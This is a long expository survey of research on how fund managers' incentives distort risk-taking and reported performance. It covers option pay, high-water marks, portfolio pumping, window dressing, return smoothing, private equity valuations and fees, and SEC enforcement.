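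In *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, Carpenter (2000) derived the optimal strategy for a risk-averse manager paid with a call option on the fund. When the fund's value is close to zero, the manager takes enormous risks, because only a huge gain could make the option pay. In other situations she may take less risk than she would with her own money. Giving her more options makes her reduce the fund's volatility, because each change in the fund's value then has a larger effect on her pay.

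Stephen Ross argued more generally in 2004 that a client cannot tell from the shape of a contract alone whether it will make the manager reckless. An option's convex payoff encourages risk, but the option also magnifies the effect of the fund's movements on the manager's income, which encourages caution. It also makes the manager richer, and people may take more or less risk as their wealth changes.

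Fear of dismissal also discourages managers from taking risks. In *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008) argue that this threat is most serious in falling markets, when fund companies earn less, close weak funds and lay off managers. In rising markets, jobs are safer and new money is plentiful, so the rewards of catching up matter more. Using US funds' holdings from 1980 to 2003, they found that managers who were behind at mid-year raised risk more than those who were ahead in rising markets, but less in falling ones. The two effects cancelled out across all years combined, which could explain why earlier studies disagreed.

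Sorting bias would produce the same pattern. Riskier funds tend to lead in rising markets and trail in falling ones, and in both cases their risk later returns to normal. Kempf and colleagues applied each share's first-half volatility to the second-half holdings, so changes in the shares' own volatility cannot explain their result. But the holdings may also drift back towards a manager's usual mix, and Schwarz found no dependence on the market after his correction. It is still plausible that employment risk restrains managers, but the difference in risk-taking between rising and falling markets is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

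Fear of dismissal may not restrain a manager who expects to lose the job anyway. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan found that funds with extremely poor first-half results increased their risk, while funds that were only moderately far behind did not. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* also finds that managers far behind their peers are more likely to increase relative risk, as are those far ahead, who have little reason to fear dismissal.

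Clients can impose a limit on risk, but a strict limit may lead managers to gamble in a crisis. *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint* (2026) models a company manager who is paid in options and must keep the probability of a large loss below a set level. Without a strict limit, the manager takes the most risk in moderate conditions and less when things are going very well or very badly. With a strict limit, the manager may gamble in very bad conditions because safe projects no longer earn enough to meet the requirement. This result depends on the assumption that riskier projects earn more on average, without which gambling would be a less useful way to recover.

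### High-water marks in hedge funds

Hedge funds often pay the manager a share of profits only when the fund's value per share passes its previous peak, or high-water mark, as Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998) describe in *High Water Marks*. Suppose an investor buys a share at $100 and it rises to $120. The manager takes 20% of the $20 gain, or $4 if we ignore the effect of fees on the share price. The price then falls to $90 and recovers to $110. The high-water mark prevents the manager from collecting another $4 for this recovery, which regains only part of the investor's loss. The manager receives no further share of profits until the price passes $120.

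A manager far below the high-water mark has reason to gamble if the contract ends in December, since small gains pay nothing. Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-Water Marks*, show that this need not be true when the contract has no fixed end. Gambling losses this year also make it harder to earn a bonus in every later year, because the mark does not come down. In their model, even a risk-neutral manager keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets and the rest in a safe one. They conclude that option-like pay encourages gambling only in combination with a limited horizon.

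In other models, managers' risk-taking depends on what happens after a loss. In Drechsler's *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks* (2010), managers cut risk after losses if investors are quick to close the fund, if the manager has poor prospects elsewhere or if the yearly management fee is high. Otherwise they gamble. A high fee makes them cautious because they would lose it if the fund closed. Braun, Riutort and Roche, in *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, find instead that the management fee encourages risk because it provides income even when there is no bonus, and that managers take more risk the further they are below the high-water mark. But when they add the threat of closure after a large loss, managers far below the mark may take less risk. The management fee therefore seems to restrain managers only if they can lose it. *The Economics of Hedge Funds* estimates that management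 fees make up most of the value of managers' total fees, so they are a large part of what managers stand to lose.

The data broadly support the models in which managers take the future into account. In *Tournament behavior in hedge funds*, Aragon and Nanda (2012) find that managers are much less likely to raise risk after poor performance if their bonus depends on a high-water mark and their fund is in little immediate danger of closing. Managers with a lot of their own money in the fund also shift risk less. Brown, Goetzmann and Park had earlier found no significant change in risk among hedge funds above or below the level at which managers start to earn a bonus.

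Timing may explain why Aragon and Nanda's result on closure seems to conflict with the idea that fear of dismissal makes managers cautious. A mutual fund manager who is somewhat behind can still keep the job by avoiding further losses, but a hedge fund manager whose investors are about to leave may need a large gain to keep the fund open. Hedge funds also choose their own contracts, so part of the effect could arise because cautious managers are more willing to accept a high-water mark.

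A high-water mark protects only investors who stay. If the investor in the example sells at $90 and moves to another hedge fund, the new manager's mark starts at the price of the new shares, and the investor pays a share of the profits while still recovering the old loss. The first manager can escape the old mark by closing the fund and opening a new one, if investors are willing to come back.

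## Window dressing, portfolio pumping and style drift

A manager can improve a fund's record without earning anything more for its investors. In window dressing, the manager of a fund that has had a poor year might sell the shares that fell and buy ones that rose in the last week of December, so that the year-end list of holdings shows the year's winners. This doesn't change the year's return. Portfolio pumping raises the return through a purchase made minutes before the market closes on 31 December. The manager buys more of a company that the fund already owns, which lifts the price used to value the whole holding. Style drift happens more slowly, as the manager changes the fund's strategy or benchmark index while keeping the same label.

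### How pumping works

A mutual fund's net asset value depends on the closing prices of its holdings. Suppose a fund with $100 million in assets and 10 million shares outstanding owns a million shares of a small company, priced at $20 each. Just before the close, the manager buys another 10,000, and the price rises 2%, to $20.40. The holding is now worth about $400,000 more, and the fund's net asset value rises from $10 to $10.04 a share.

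If the company's share price falls back the next morning, the fund has moved 0.4 percentage points of return from January to December. A saver who put in $10,000 on 31 December loses about $40, and anyone who sold that evening gains at the expense of those who stayed. Regulators treat the practice as illegal manipulation.

*Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) looked for this pattern in the daily returns of 2,829 US equity funds from 1985 to 1997 and in fund indices up to 2000. On the last day of the year, 80% of funds beat the S&P 500, but only 37% did so the next day. The table shows how much the indices for different kinds of fund outperformed or underperformed S&P 500 funds.

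| Funds investing in | Last day of year | Next day | Last day of other quarters | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fast-growing companies | +1.74% | −0.96% | +0.87% | −0.83% |
| Small, cheaply priced companies | +1.41% | −0.30% | +0.59% | −0.33% |
| Large, fast-growing companies | +0.37% | −0.33% | +0.15% | −0.17% |
| Large, cheaply priced companies | +0.25% | −0.17% | +0.04% | +0.05% |

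Over a year's four quarter-ends, the inflation adds up to about 0.5% for large-company funds and well over 2% for small-company funds, whose holdings have prices that are easier to move. Selling shares in December to cut taxes could explain a January effect, but not the same pattern in March, June and September. Regular month-end deposits do not explain the pattern either, since other month-ends showed little inflation.

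Carhart and colleagues then asked which managers had a reason to pump. If the aim were to beat the S&P 500, many funds should finish the year just above it and few just below. Among 15,541 yearly returns, 86 fell short by 0.1 points, 81 tied and 74 won by 0.1 points, so returns did not cluster just above the index. The effect was strongest among the top 5% of funds, which beat the index by 1.11% on the last day of the year, against 0.62% for the rest, and had a larger reversal the next day. This fits Sirri and Tufano's finding that flows are convex in performance, so that a little extra return attracts the most new money when a fund is already a leader.

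The timing of the price rises also fits portfolio pumping. Shares in the smallest fifth of companies rose by more than 1% in the last half-hour of the year, and trading in the final five minutes was 27% above normal. Shares that the top funds held rose and then fell back more than similar shares that they did not hold. But Carhart and colleagues could not see who had placed the orders.

### What managers' own trades show

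Hu, McLean and colleagues (2014), in *The year-end trading activities of institutional investors*, examined a large sample of institutions' orders. They found that institutions bought less than usual at year-end, but prices rose because institutions sold even less. Ang (2014), in a work of the same title, explains that the data came directly from investment managers' trading systems and ran from 1999 to 2010.

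A manager who postpones a sale until January also keeps the closing price up, but this is hard to call manipulation because nobody has to sell on a particular day. Hu and colleagues did find one sign of pumping, institutions' tendency to buy shares in which they already had large positions. Their results probably mean that Carhart and colleagues measured the distortion correctly but attributed too much of it to aggressive buying. Most of the newer data also come from years when regulators were already watching for pumping.

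Other trading records support the original suspicion. *Portfolio pumping* (2009) reports that on the last day of the quarter, active managers tended to buy hard-to-trade shares in which they were already overweight. Poor performers did this more than others, which suggests that fear of losing one's job can be as strong a motive as the hope of attracting new money. Li and Wu (2020), in *Portfolio Pumping and Fund Performance Ranking*, collected the pay policies of 60 Chinese fund companies and found more pumping near critical points in the performance ranking, where a manager gains a lot from moving up a few places.

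Hedge funds have the same motive, since a higher closing value can increase their share of the profits. Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues (2011), in *Do Hedge Funds Manipulate Stock Prices?*, studied the shares that hedge funds owned most heavily. These shares rose by an abnormal 0.30% on the last day of the quarter and lost 0.25% the next day. About half of the rise came in the last 20 minutes of trading, and it reversed in the first ten minutes of the following day. The pattern was strongest in small hedge funds with few holdings. Pushing up prices would not have cost them much, because in the less liquid half of the market, trades worth under $500,000 were associated with a 1% price change.

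### The decline after 2001

*The rise and fall of portfolio pumping among U.S. mutual funds* (Duong and Meschke, 2020) describes how pumping by mutual funds fell sharply once it became well known. *Essays on Agency Conflicts in Mutual Funds* (Duong, 2008) gives figures from an early version of that research. The measure counts only shares that beat the S&P 500 in the last half-hour of the quarter and trailed it the next day. It compares the result with ordinary days, when some shares do this by chance.

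From 1993 to 2001, pumping added about 0.10% to the average fund's quarterly return and 0.21% to that of small-company funds. In 2001 it inflated fund values by roughly $2.2 billion. From 2002 to 2006 the average effect was indistinguishable from zero, and even in small-company funds it was below 0.02%.

The fall has two plausible explanations. Hedge funds and other traders may have learned to sell into the last-minute buying, so that the managers' orders continued but stopped moving prices. Or managers may have stopped because the press and the SEC had taken notice. Pumping was already illegal, so no new law was needed. In the shares that had shown the pattern most often, Duong found that the extra trading volume in the last half-hour fell after 2001, which points to the second explanation.

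Hedge funds seem to have stopped portfolio pumping about a decade later. Cui and Kolokolova (2025), in *Do hedge funds still manipulate stock prices?*, confirm the practice for 2000 to 2010 but find no evidence of it from 2011 to 2019. They attribute the change to SEC lawsuits, press attention, and investors no longer sending more money to hedge funds whose portfolios do well at the end of a quarter.

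Some mutual fund managers may have become more discreet about portfolio pumping. *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?* (Kim, 2020) finds higher returns on the last day of the month among funds close to gaining or losing a Morningstar star. After 2002, this pattern moved from quarter-ends to other month-ends, which attract less attention. The pattern disappeared when Kim ranked the funds by a formula that Morningstar was not using at the time, so general month-end buying is an unlikely cause. But the extra return was at most about $1.35 on a $10,000 investment.

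*Portfolio Pumping in Mutual Fund Families* (Wang, 2017) reports that after 2002 other funds in the same company began buying the shares that its star funds held, which meant the star funds' managers placed no suspicious orders themselves. The managers who helped most received 1.8% more new money in the next quarter than those who helped least. *Portfolio Pumping and Managerial Structure* reports that inflation from pumping is 45% lower in funds run by teams than in funds with a single manager, which suggests that pumping is also harder to arrange among colleagues.

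### Window dressing with winning shares

Window dressing is harder to detect, because a manager may buy a recent winner in the honest belief that it will keep rising. Agarwal, Gay and Ling, in *Window dressing in mutual funds*, look for funds whose holdings seem too good for their returns. They rank funds from 1 (best) to 100 (worst) in three ways: by return over the quarter, by the share of assets in winning stocks, and by the share in losing stocks, where a small share earns a good rank. They then calculate

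rank gap = [return rank − ½ × (winner rank + loser rank)] / 200

Suppose a fund ranks 90th by return, but 20th for its winners and 30th for its losers. The average of the last two ranks is 25, so its rank gap is (90 − 25) / 200, or 0.325, close to the maximum of 0.495. If the fund had owned those shares all quarter, it should have done much better, so the manager probably bought them late.

A manager might risk investors noticing the same mismatch because good returns before the holdings are published could explain it away. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a fund may wait up to 60 days after the quarter ends to publish its holdings. If the fund does well in those weeks, investors may conclude that the manager has learned to pick better shares, but if it does badly, they will suspect window dressing. In data on 2,623 US funds from 1998 to 2008, suspected window dressers with poor returns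 during the delay attracted less money than other funds. Those with good returns attracted at least as much as other funds, but clearly more in only one of four tests. The risk is unattractive for a skilled manager, and suspected window dressers tended to have weak records.

Their clients also did badly in the following quarter, when the tenth of funds with the largest rank gaps earned an alpha 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points lower than other funds, after the researchers adjusted for past performance. A second measure, which compares a fund's actual return with what its quarter-end holdings would have earned over the whole quarter, shows a shortfall of 0.4 to 0.6 points. On the nurse's $125,000, the smaller estimate is $250 to $375 a quarter.

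Window dressing accounts for only part of this. Buying winners and selling losers cost the funds with the largest rank gaps about 0.1% a quarter in trading expenses, excluding the expense of selling other shares to pay for the purchases. Much of the rest probably reflects poor judgement, which would have hurt clients anyway.

Hu and colleagues found no window dressing in their trading data, where institutions were no more likely to buy past winners or sell past losers at the end of a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues reply that those data combine the trades of many funds at one institution, and that funds publish their holdings at the end of their own financial quarters, which need not match the calendar. The reply is reasonable, but the rank gap also has a weakness, because some funds will always rank in its top tenth even if nobody is window dressing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also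 checked the timing. They found that suspected funds' returns moved more closely with those of winning shares in the last month of the quarter, as they would if the funds were window dressing.

Lynch, Puckett and Yan (2014) found in *Institutions and the turn-of-the-year effect* that pension funds sold unusual amounts of small, poorly performing shares in the last days of December. US pension funds generally pay no tax on investment gains, so they had no tax reason to sell. Window dressing most likely exists among some struggling managers without being common enough to show up in the average institution's trades.

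### Green window dressing

The evidence is stronger for funds that promise to invest sustainably. Morningstar gives such funds one to five globes, based mainly on the holdings they disclose a few times a year. Parise and Rubin (2025), in *How Mutual Funds Game ESG Disclosure*, estimated how closely funds' daily returns followed an index of companies with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. The average sustainable fund's sensitivity to that index rose by about 0.12, or almost half, in the ten days before disclosure and then dropped back.

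The rise and fall did not appear around randomly chosen dates, in index funds, or in the years before Morningstar introduced the globes. The pattern follows the disclosure calendar so closely that an innocent explanation is hard to find. *Inferring Mutual Fund Intra-Quarter Trading* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by another method. Once a fund trades, its daily return starts to differ from that of its published portfolio, and researchers can use the difference to estimate when and how much it traded. Since 2015, funds have bought shares with high ESG scores before quarter-ends and reversed the trades soon afterwards. *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window Dressing by Mutual Funds* finds that the swing increases most in funds close to a rating threshold and in those with poor recent returns.

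The harm is unusual because these clients lose the sustainable portfolio they asked for but may not lose money. Parise and Rubin find that after disclosure the funds outperform the portfolios they have just published, which suggests they have moved into shares with higher expected returns. Institutions, however, put more money into the funds that did this most, and Parise and Rubin suspect some are content with a fund that satisfies their ESG rules on paper and earns a market return. In that case, the harm may fall instead on the pension savers or donors who wanted the rules.

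### Style drift and convenient yardsticks

A fund's style can change without any breach of trust. A fund that buys small companies will drift towards larger ones if their shares rise and the manager keeps them. A manager who usually buys cheap shares may find good value among technology companies after a crash, and a broad mandate is meant to allow such decisions. Keith Brown and W. V. Harlow found that funds with a consistent style tended to perform better, whereas Russ Wermers found that managers who drifted more went on to earn higher returns, so drift alone is little guide to a manager's loyalty. It becomes an agency cost when it exposes clients to a risk they did not agree to, or makes ordinary results look like skill.

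In 2005, Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Raghavendra Rau studied US equity funds that had changed their names to match a style in fashion, such as adding "growth" when growth shares were doing well. Over the next year these funds attracted extra money equal to 28% of their assets, but their performance did not improve. They attracted about as much whether or not their holdings matched the new name. A $1 billion fund that charges 1% would earn an extra $2.8 million a year in fees from such an inflow.

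A fund can also choose a benchmark that does not match its investment style. Berk Sensoy reported in 2009 that almost a third of diversified US equity funds named such an index in their prospectus. Suppose small-company shares return 12% and the S&P 500 returns 9%. A small-company fund that earns 11% trails its natural benchmark by one point but beats the S&P 500 by two. Sensoy found that beating the mismatched index attracted new money even after he controlled for better measures of performance. Some funds may name the S&P 500 only because savers have heard of it, but they still profit from the mismatch.

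Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi found that funds also change their benchmarks once returns are known, tending to add indices with low past returns and drop those with high ones. If a fund has earned 8% a year for five years while its index earned 9%, switching to an index that earned 7% makes the fund appear to have outperformed. US rules require a fund that changes its index to explain why and to show the old index alongside the new one for a time, but after that the old index is no longer shown. Funds with high fees and poor records were more likely to make such changes, and they attracted money afterwards although they continued to underperform.

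Bond funds can also gain by overstating the credit quality of their bonds, because investors judge them on it as well as on returns. In a 2021 paper, Huaizhi Chen, Lauren Cohen and Umit Gurun compared the credit quality that funds reported to Morningstar with the bonds listed in their official filings. They found that up to 31.4% of funds looked safer in Morningstar's data than their holdings justified. Riskier bonds pay more interest, so these funds seemed to outperform the funds they were grouped with, and they received more Morningstar stars and more new money. Compared with funds that had the same actual risk, their performance was mediocre. Morningstar disputed the findings, partly over how the researchers had treated bonds without a rating in its data. If the researchers are right, clients were carrying a risk of loss that would become visible only when low-quality bonds fell in price.

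US regulation deals mainly with fund names. The SEC's names rule requires a fund whose name suggests a particular kind of investment to keep at least 80% of its assets in that kind of investment. In 2023 the SEC extended the rule to names that suggest investments with particular characteristics, including "growth", "value" and ESG terms. The amended rule requires funds to check their holdings against the name at least quarterly and, if they fall below 80%, normally to return to compliance within 90 days. In March 2025 the SEC postponed the compliance dates to 11 June 2026 for fund groups with at least $1 billion in assets and 11 December 2026 for smaller ones, with some allowance for each fund's financial year.

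The extended rule would catch a fund that called itself "growth" but bought mostly something else. It does little to stop a small-company fund from comparing itself with the S&P 500. A quarterly check also does not stop a manager from buying green shares in time for the end of the quarter and selling them the week after.

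## Self-reported values and hidden charges in hedge funds and private equity

A mutual fund manager who wants a higher closing price for a stock has to buy shares, but a manager whose asset has no market price can raise its reported value by changing an estimate. Many hedge funds and nearly all private equity funds hold such assets. Their managers also often calculate the fees and decide which expenses the investors pay.

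### How smoothing hides risk

Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge-Fund Returns*, treat a fund's reported return as a weighted average of its true returns in the current month and earlier ones. With three months, the model is

reported return = θ₀ × this month's return + θ₁ × last month's + θ₂ × the month before's

The weights add up to 1, so a fund eventually reports every gain or loss in full. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a fund loses 10% in March and has returns of zero in April and May. It reports losses of 5% for March, 3% for April and 2% for May.

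This delay makes the fund look safer than it is. If true returns are uncorrelated from month to month, reported volatility is the true volatility multiplied by

√(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = √0.38 ≈ 0.62

A fund with a true volatility of 10% therefore reports about 6.2%. Its average return stays the same, so its Sharpe ratio (average return above cash, divided by volatility) is overstated by 62%. An investor who compares the fund with the market month by month will measure only half of its true sensitivity to the market.

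Smoothing also moves money between investors. If the fund in the example began March with $100 million, an investor who owned a tenth of it and left at the end of the month would receive $9.5 million for a stake worth $9 million. The remaining investors would bear the $0.5 million difference.

### Illiquid assets or deceit

Smoothed returns are serially correlated, so good months tend to follow good months and bad months tend to follow bad ones. With the weights above, the correlation between consecutive months' reported returns is about 0.55. Getmansky and colleagues find that hedge fund returns often show such correlation, and conclude that illiquid assets are the most likely cause. If a bond last traded in January, even an honest valuer in March may start from the January price and adjust only partly for later news, which smooths the fund's returns.

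An honest delay in reporting should affect gains and losses alike, while a manager who fears withdrawals has reason to report gains at once and spread losses over time. Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool found this asymmetry in 2008. But Cassar and Gerakos (2009) point out in *Hedge Funds* that Bollen and Pool could not see how the funds priced their assets.

Cassar and Gerakos used a research firm's reports on individual funds. Returns were least smooth in funds that took most of their prices from exchanges, and smoothest in those that used dealers' quotes or the manager's own estimates. They were also smoother when the manager priced the assets without outside oversight. Hiring a reputable auditor made no difference, perhaps because auditors check the annual accounts and not the monthly reports.

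Investment style and the type of portfolio explained 14% to 24% of the differences in smoothing between funds, and pricing arrangements explained another 4% to 9%. Illiquidity therefore seems to matter more than deceit as a cause of smoothing. The effect of pricing arrangements may also partly reflect illiquidity, because managers turn to dealers or their own models for prices when an asset rarely trades.

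### The missing small losses

Bollen and Pool (2009) found in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* that hedge funds report far more small monthly gains than small losses. Their data covered more than 215,000 monthly returns from 1994 to 2005, and nearly 10% looked distorted, according to Vanderbilt University's *Hedge fund study reveals distorted reporting* (2008). The gap disappeared in the three months before an audit. It also disappeared when the researchers combined returns over two months, as it would if managers who hid a small loss had to report it a month later. Funds did not round up their annual returns, according to InvestmentNews' *Hedge fund fudging scrutinized*.

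Fees could produce much the same pattern. A manager who takes 20% of profits turns a gain of 1% into 0.8% but leaves a loss of 1% unchanged. Returns between 0% and 1% before fees therefore fall between 0% and 0.8% after fees, which makes small gains look 25% more common. In *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting?*, Jorion and Schwarz show that funds without a profit share have no gap, but that one appears when a hypothetical profit share is deducted. When they examined returns before fees, the gap vanished in hedge funds that bet on and against shares. It shrank but remained in funds with less liquid assets. They attribute the remaining gap to the assets themselves, including bonds whose yields could not fall below zero.

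Chan (2021), in *Discontinuities in Returns*, proposes another innocent cause of the gap. Income can turn a small loss into a small gain, as when a share falls 0.3% but pays a dividend of 0.5%. Chan studied confidential filings by Australian pension funds, which report income separately from changes in the value of assets. The gap appeared in total returns but not in changes in value, where a manager's flattering estimates would appear. Chan also found the gap in the returns of US listed shares, whose value no fund manager estimates.

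These explanations account for much of the original result. They do not easily explain why the gap disappears before audits, since fees and dividends affect those months too. They also do not easily explain why Cassar and Gerakos found more small gains than small losses where dealers or managers supplied the prices. Some managers probably do round small losses up, but far fewer than the 10% figure suggests.

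### Gains held back until December

Hedge fund managers usually collect a share of profits once a year, so they have a reason to report high returns in December. In *Do hedge funds manage their reported returns?*, Agarwal, Daniel and Naik (2009) compared December returns with those in the rest of the year between 1994 and 2006. The average fund earned 1.26 percentage points more in December than in an average month from January to November. After adjusting for risk and high December market returns, they found a gap of 0.44 points. The gap was 0.70 points for funds already far enough ahead to earn a profit share, while funds too far behind to earn one showed no December spike.

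Portfolio pumping by mutual funds that held the same shares could explain at most 0.03 points. Agarwal and colleagues found strong evidence that managers understated gains earlier in the year and added them back in December, but only weak evidence that they raised December returns at the expense of the following January's.

A manager who waits until December to report a gain made in March has a reserve to cover a bad month in between, and investors put more money into funds that report more positive months. The delay does not change the year's return, so it cannot by itself raise the manager's share of that year's profit. An investor who withdraws in September, however, leaves part of her gain to the remaining investors.

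Caution could also explain why the spikes were largest in funds that had a good year, whose managers had earned a profit share, because a cautious manager might wait for the year-end audit before raising the value of assets that are hard to price. But the spike was also larger in funds that let investors leave quickly, 0.59 points against 0.33. These funds tend to hold more liquid assets, so caution should have made their spikes smaller. Fear of withdrawals is a better explanation.

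### Valuing companies while raising the next fund

A private equity firm typically starts raising its next fund in the third to sixth year of the current one, when the current fund may have sold few of its companies. Investors must therefore judge the firm partly by its own estimates of what the unsold companies are worth. Barber and Yasuda (2015) report in *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* that buyout firms whose current fund ranked in the top quarter raised a new fund at 5.7 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter.

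In *How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?*, Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke examined 761 fund investments made by CalPERS, California's public employee pension system. Most valuations were cautious, and on average they understated what the funds later paid out by about 35%. During fundraising, however, reported values were too high and then gradually fell back. Fortune's *Private equity's fundraising spin* (2013) quotes the researchers as finding this pattern "hard to rationalize" except as an upward bias in valuations during fundraising.

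A peak in performance can have an honest cause, because a firm that has just sold a company at a good price has good reason to raise money then. Barber and Yasuda grouped more than 800 US funds by how much they had already sold. The peaks were highest in funds that had sold a lot, which is consistent with honest timing. But small, young or less reputable firms that had sold little also showed peaks, followed by larger and more frequent write-downs after they raised the new money.

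Niklas Huether's *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) examines 2,451 investments by 121 US buyout funds and reports no sign of inflated values. Funds with weak reputations invested slowly at first, then hurried to spend the rest of their money before asking for more. In the last year before fundraising, they overpaid for companies by about 35%, and those companies later fell in value. If Huether is right, the firms reported honestly, but their current investors still paid for the effort to raise the next fund.

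Overstating values may not help managers raise money. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2018), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, studied 2,071 buyout and venture funds (venture funds invest in young companies). Some weak performers exaggerated their values, but firms with aggressive valuations were less likely to raise another fund. Strong performers had reason to be conservative. Investors seem to see through much of the exaggeration, but they have to pay for the research that lets them do so, and that expense is part of the agency cost.

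### When investors prefer smooth numbers

Some investors may not want accurate values. Jackson, Ling and Naranjo (2023), in *Catering and Return Manipulation in Private Equity*, studied private funds that buy commercial property. The funds' reported values reflected only about a third of a move in listed property shares within a year. If listed property fell by 10%, a typical fund would report a loss of about 1.3% that quarter and 3.3% over the year.

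The chief investment officer of Idaho's public pension system called the effect "phony happiness" and said he welcomed it. Officials judged over a few years may prefer smooth returns even if members' pensions depend on results over decades. In that case the fund manager isn't deceiving the officials who signed the contract, but members and taxpayers bear the cost if the plan takes more risk than its reports show.

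Jackson and colleagues also examined the internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly rate that private equity firms usually advertise. During fundraising, funds that made up a large part of their investors' portfolios raised their reported IRR by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Other funds raised it by 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. Most of the increase came from the timing of payments, not from inflated asset values.

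Timing has this effect because the IRR depends on how long the fund uses the investors' money. Suppose a fund buys a company for $100 million and sells it three years later for $150 million. Investors who pay at the start earn 14.5% a year. If the fund borrows the $100 million for the first year at 6%, investors pay a year later and receive $144 million after interest, or 20% a year. The loan raises the IRR but reduces investors' profit by $6 million, although they have the use of their cash for another year. Sefiloglu (2023) estimates that biases in the IRR add around 3 points a year to an average reported return of about 12%.

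This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' evidence that investors punish aggressive valuations. The sale of a company usually reveals that its value was inflated, but an IRR raised by changing the timing of payments stays high.

### Private credit and second-hand stakes

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, and their loans rarely trade. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that BlackRock had valued its loans to Renovo Home Partners, a US home-improvement company, at face value about a month before writing them down to zero. In January 2026, TCP Capital, one of BlackRock's lending funds, announced that its net asset value per share had fallen about 19% in a quarter.

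A borrower can fail suddenly, so a large write-down does not prove that the manager lied earlier. But a buyer seems very unlikely to have paid full price for Renovo's loans a month before the company collapsed. Managers can point to sales that support their valuations. Blue Owl, another large private lender, announced in February 2026 that it was selling $1.4 billion of loans at 99.7% of face value. The sale is good evidence of what those loans were worth, but weaker evidence about the loans Blue Owl kept.

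Critics have also objected to how some funds account for second-hand stakes. Private equity firms increasingly sell individuals "evergreen" funds, which have no fixed end date. Many of these funds buy stakes in older funds, usually at a discount, from investors who want to leave early. US accounting rules generally allow the buyer to record the stake at the value the older fund's manager reports. If an evergreen fund pays $85 million for a stake with a reported value of $100 million, it can book a gain of $15 million, or almost 18%, even though the companies in the older fund have not changed. With a profit share of 12.5%, the manager earns about $1.9 million from the purchase.

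The gain may be real, since a seller who needs cash quickly will accept less than the stake is worth. But the price is what an independent buyer paid, while the reported value is an estimate that may be out of date. Klement's *When looking at private investments, the past is prologue* reports that roughly one in five investments in a typical portfolio had gone twelve months without a new valuation. Axios' *Private equity's tail risk* (2025) describes an analysis of 1,200 US buyout funds by the advisory firm Upwelling, which found that performance peaks by the tenth year and then declines. A discounted price for a stake in a fund of about that age could therefore be fair. Comparing the recorded values with the cash the stakes eventually return would show which explanation is right.

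### What a private equity fund charges

Valuations directly affect fees in funds that charge a percentage of current asset value. Fees are more complicated in a traditional private equity fund. Suppose investors commit $1 billion to a ten-year fund. The firm charges a management fee of 2% a year on the full amount for the first five years. For the remaining five, it charges 2% a year on the cost of the companies it still owns, which averages $400 million. The fees total $140 million, $100 million in the first period and $40 million in the second, which leaves $860 million to invest.

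The firm also takes carried interest, usually 20% of the fund's profit after management fees, if investors first earn a minimum return, such as 8% a year. If the companies sell for $1,840 million, the profit is $840 million and the carried interest is $168 million.

The firm can also charge the companies transaction fees when the fund buys or sells them and monitoring fees for advice in between. The firm controls their boards, so it is in effect on both sides of the contract. Many funds have an offset, which reduces the management fee by some or all of what the companies pay. The table assumes that the companies pay $40 million in such fees, that this lowers their sale price by the same amount, and that the fund owns them outright.

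| Company fees and offset | Management fee | Company fees | Carried interest | Firm receives | Investors' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company fees | $140m | – | $168m | $308m | $672m |
| $40m, no offset | $140m | $40m | $160m | $340m | $640m |
| $40m, half offset | $120m | $40m | $164m | $324m | $656m |
| $40m, full offset | $100m | $40m | $168m | $308m | $672m |

Without an offset, the firm collects an extra $40 million in fees and receives $8 million less in carried interest, so it gains $32 million and investors lose the same amount. A full offset eliminates the investors' loss.

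In a 2018 study, Ludovic Phalippou, Christian Rauch and Marc Umber found that over two decades private equity firms had collected about $20 billion in fees from the companies they owned, more than 6% of the equity they had invested. The fees did not vary with the companies' characteristics or the firms' performance, though we might expect them to if they paid for useful work. Some firms consistently charged much more than others. The $20 billion overstates investors' losses, because offsets returned part of it. Firms that charged the least raised more money after the financial crisis, so investors may have started to notice the fees.

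Investors in the same fund can also pay different fees. Juliane Begenau and Emil Siriwardane compared the net returns that US public pension plans earned from the same private funds. The plans owned the same assets, so the researchers attributed differences in returns mainly to fees. Most funds seemed to have two price levels, and some plans repeatedly paid the higher one. In an early version of the research, they estimated that the plans would have earned about $45 billion more, on investments of some $500 billion, if each had received the best terms observed in its funds.

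Larger and more experienced plans tended to pay less, possibly because of ordinary volume discounts, but size and experience explained only part of the difference. Plans could not realistically have saved the $45 billion, because a firm that had to offer everyone its lowest price would probably raise that price.

Investors have sometimes not known how much carried interest they paid, because the private equity firm deducts it before distributing profits. *Public pensions keep faltering on private equity* (Primack, 2015) reported that CalPERS was only then preparing to publish its total, which turned out to be $3.4 billion since 1990.

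### Charges that investors had not agreed to

In 2014 Andrew Bowden, who ran the SEC's examinations, reported on the agency's first broad inspection of private equity advisers. When examiners looked at how firms handled fees and expenses, they found violations of the law or serious weaknesses in controls more than half the time. That figure includes poor controls, and examiners do not choose firms at random, so it does not show that half of the industry was breaking the law. Bowden said that some firms described members of their own team as outside consultants and charged their pay to the fund or its companies without reducing the management fee.

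The SEC then brought cases against three of the largest firms, which all settled without admitting or denying its findings.

- KKR paid nearly $30 million in 2015. It had charged its main funds for the cost of deals that fell through, but almost none of that cost to co-investors, including its own executives, who would have shared in the deals if they had succeeded. The SEC put the misallocated expenses at more than $17 million.
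- Blackstone paid nearly $39 million in the same year, mostly over accelerated monitoring fees. It had also negotiated a larger discount from a law firm for itself than for its funds.
- Apollo paid about $52.7 million in 2016. Its case also involved accelerated monitoring fees, as well as a senior partner who had charged personal expenses to the funds.

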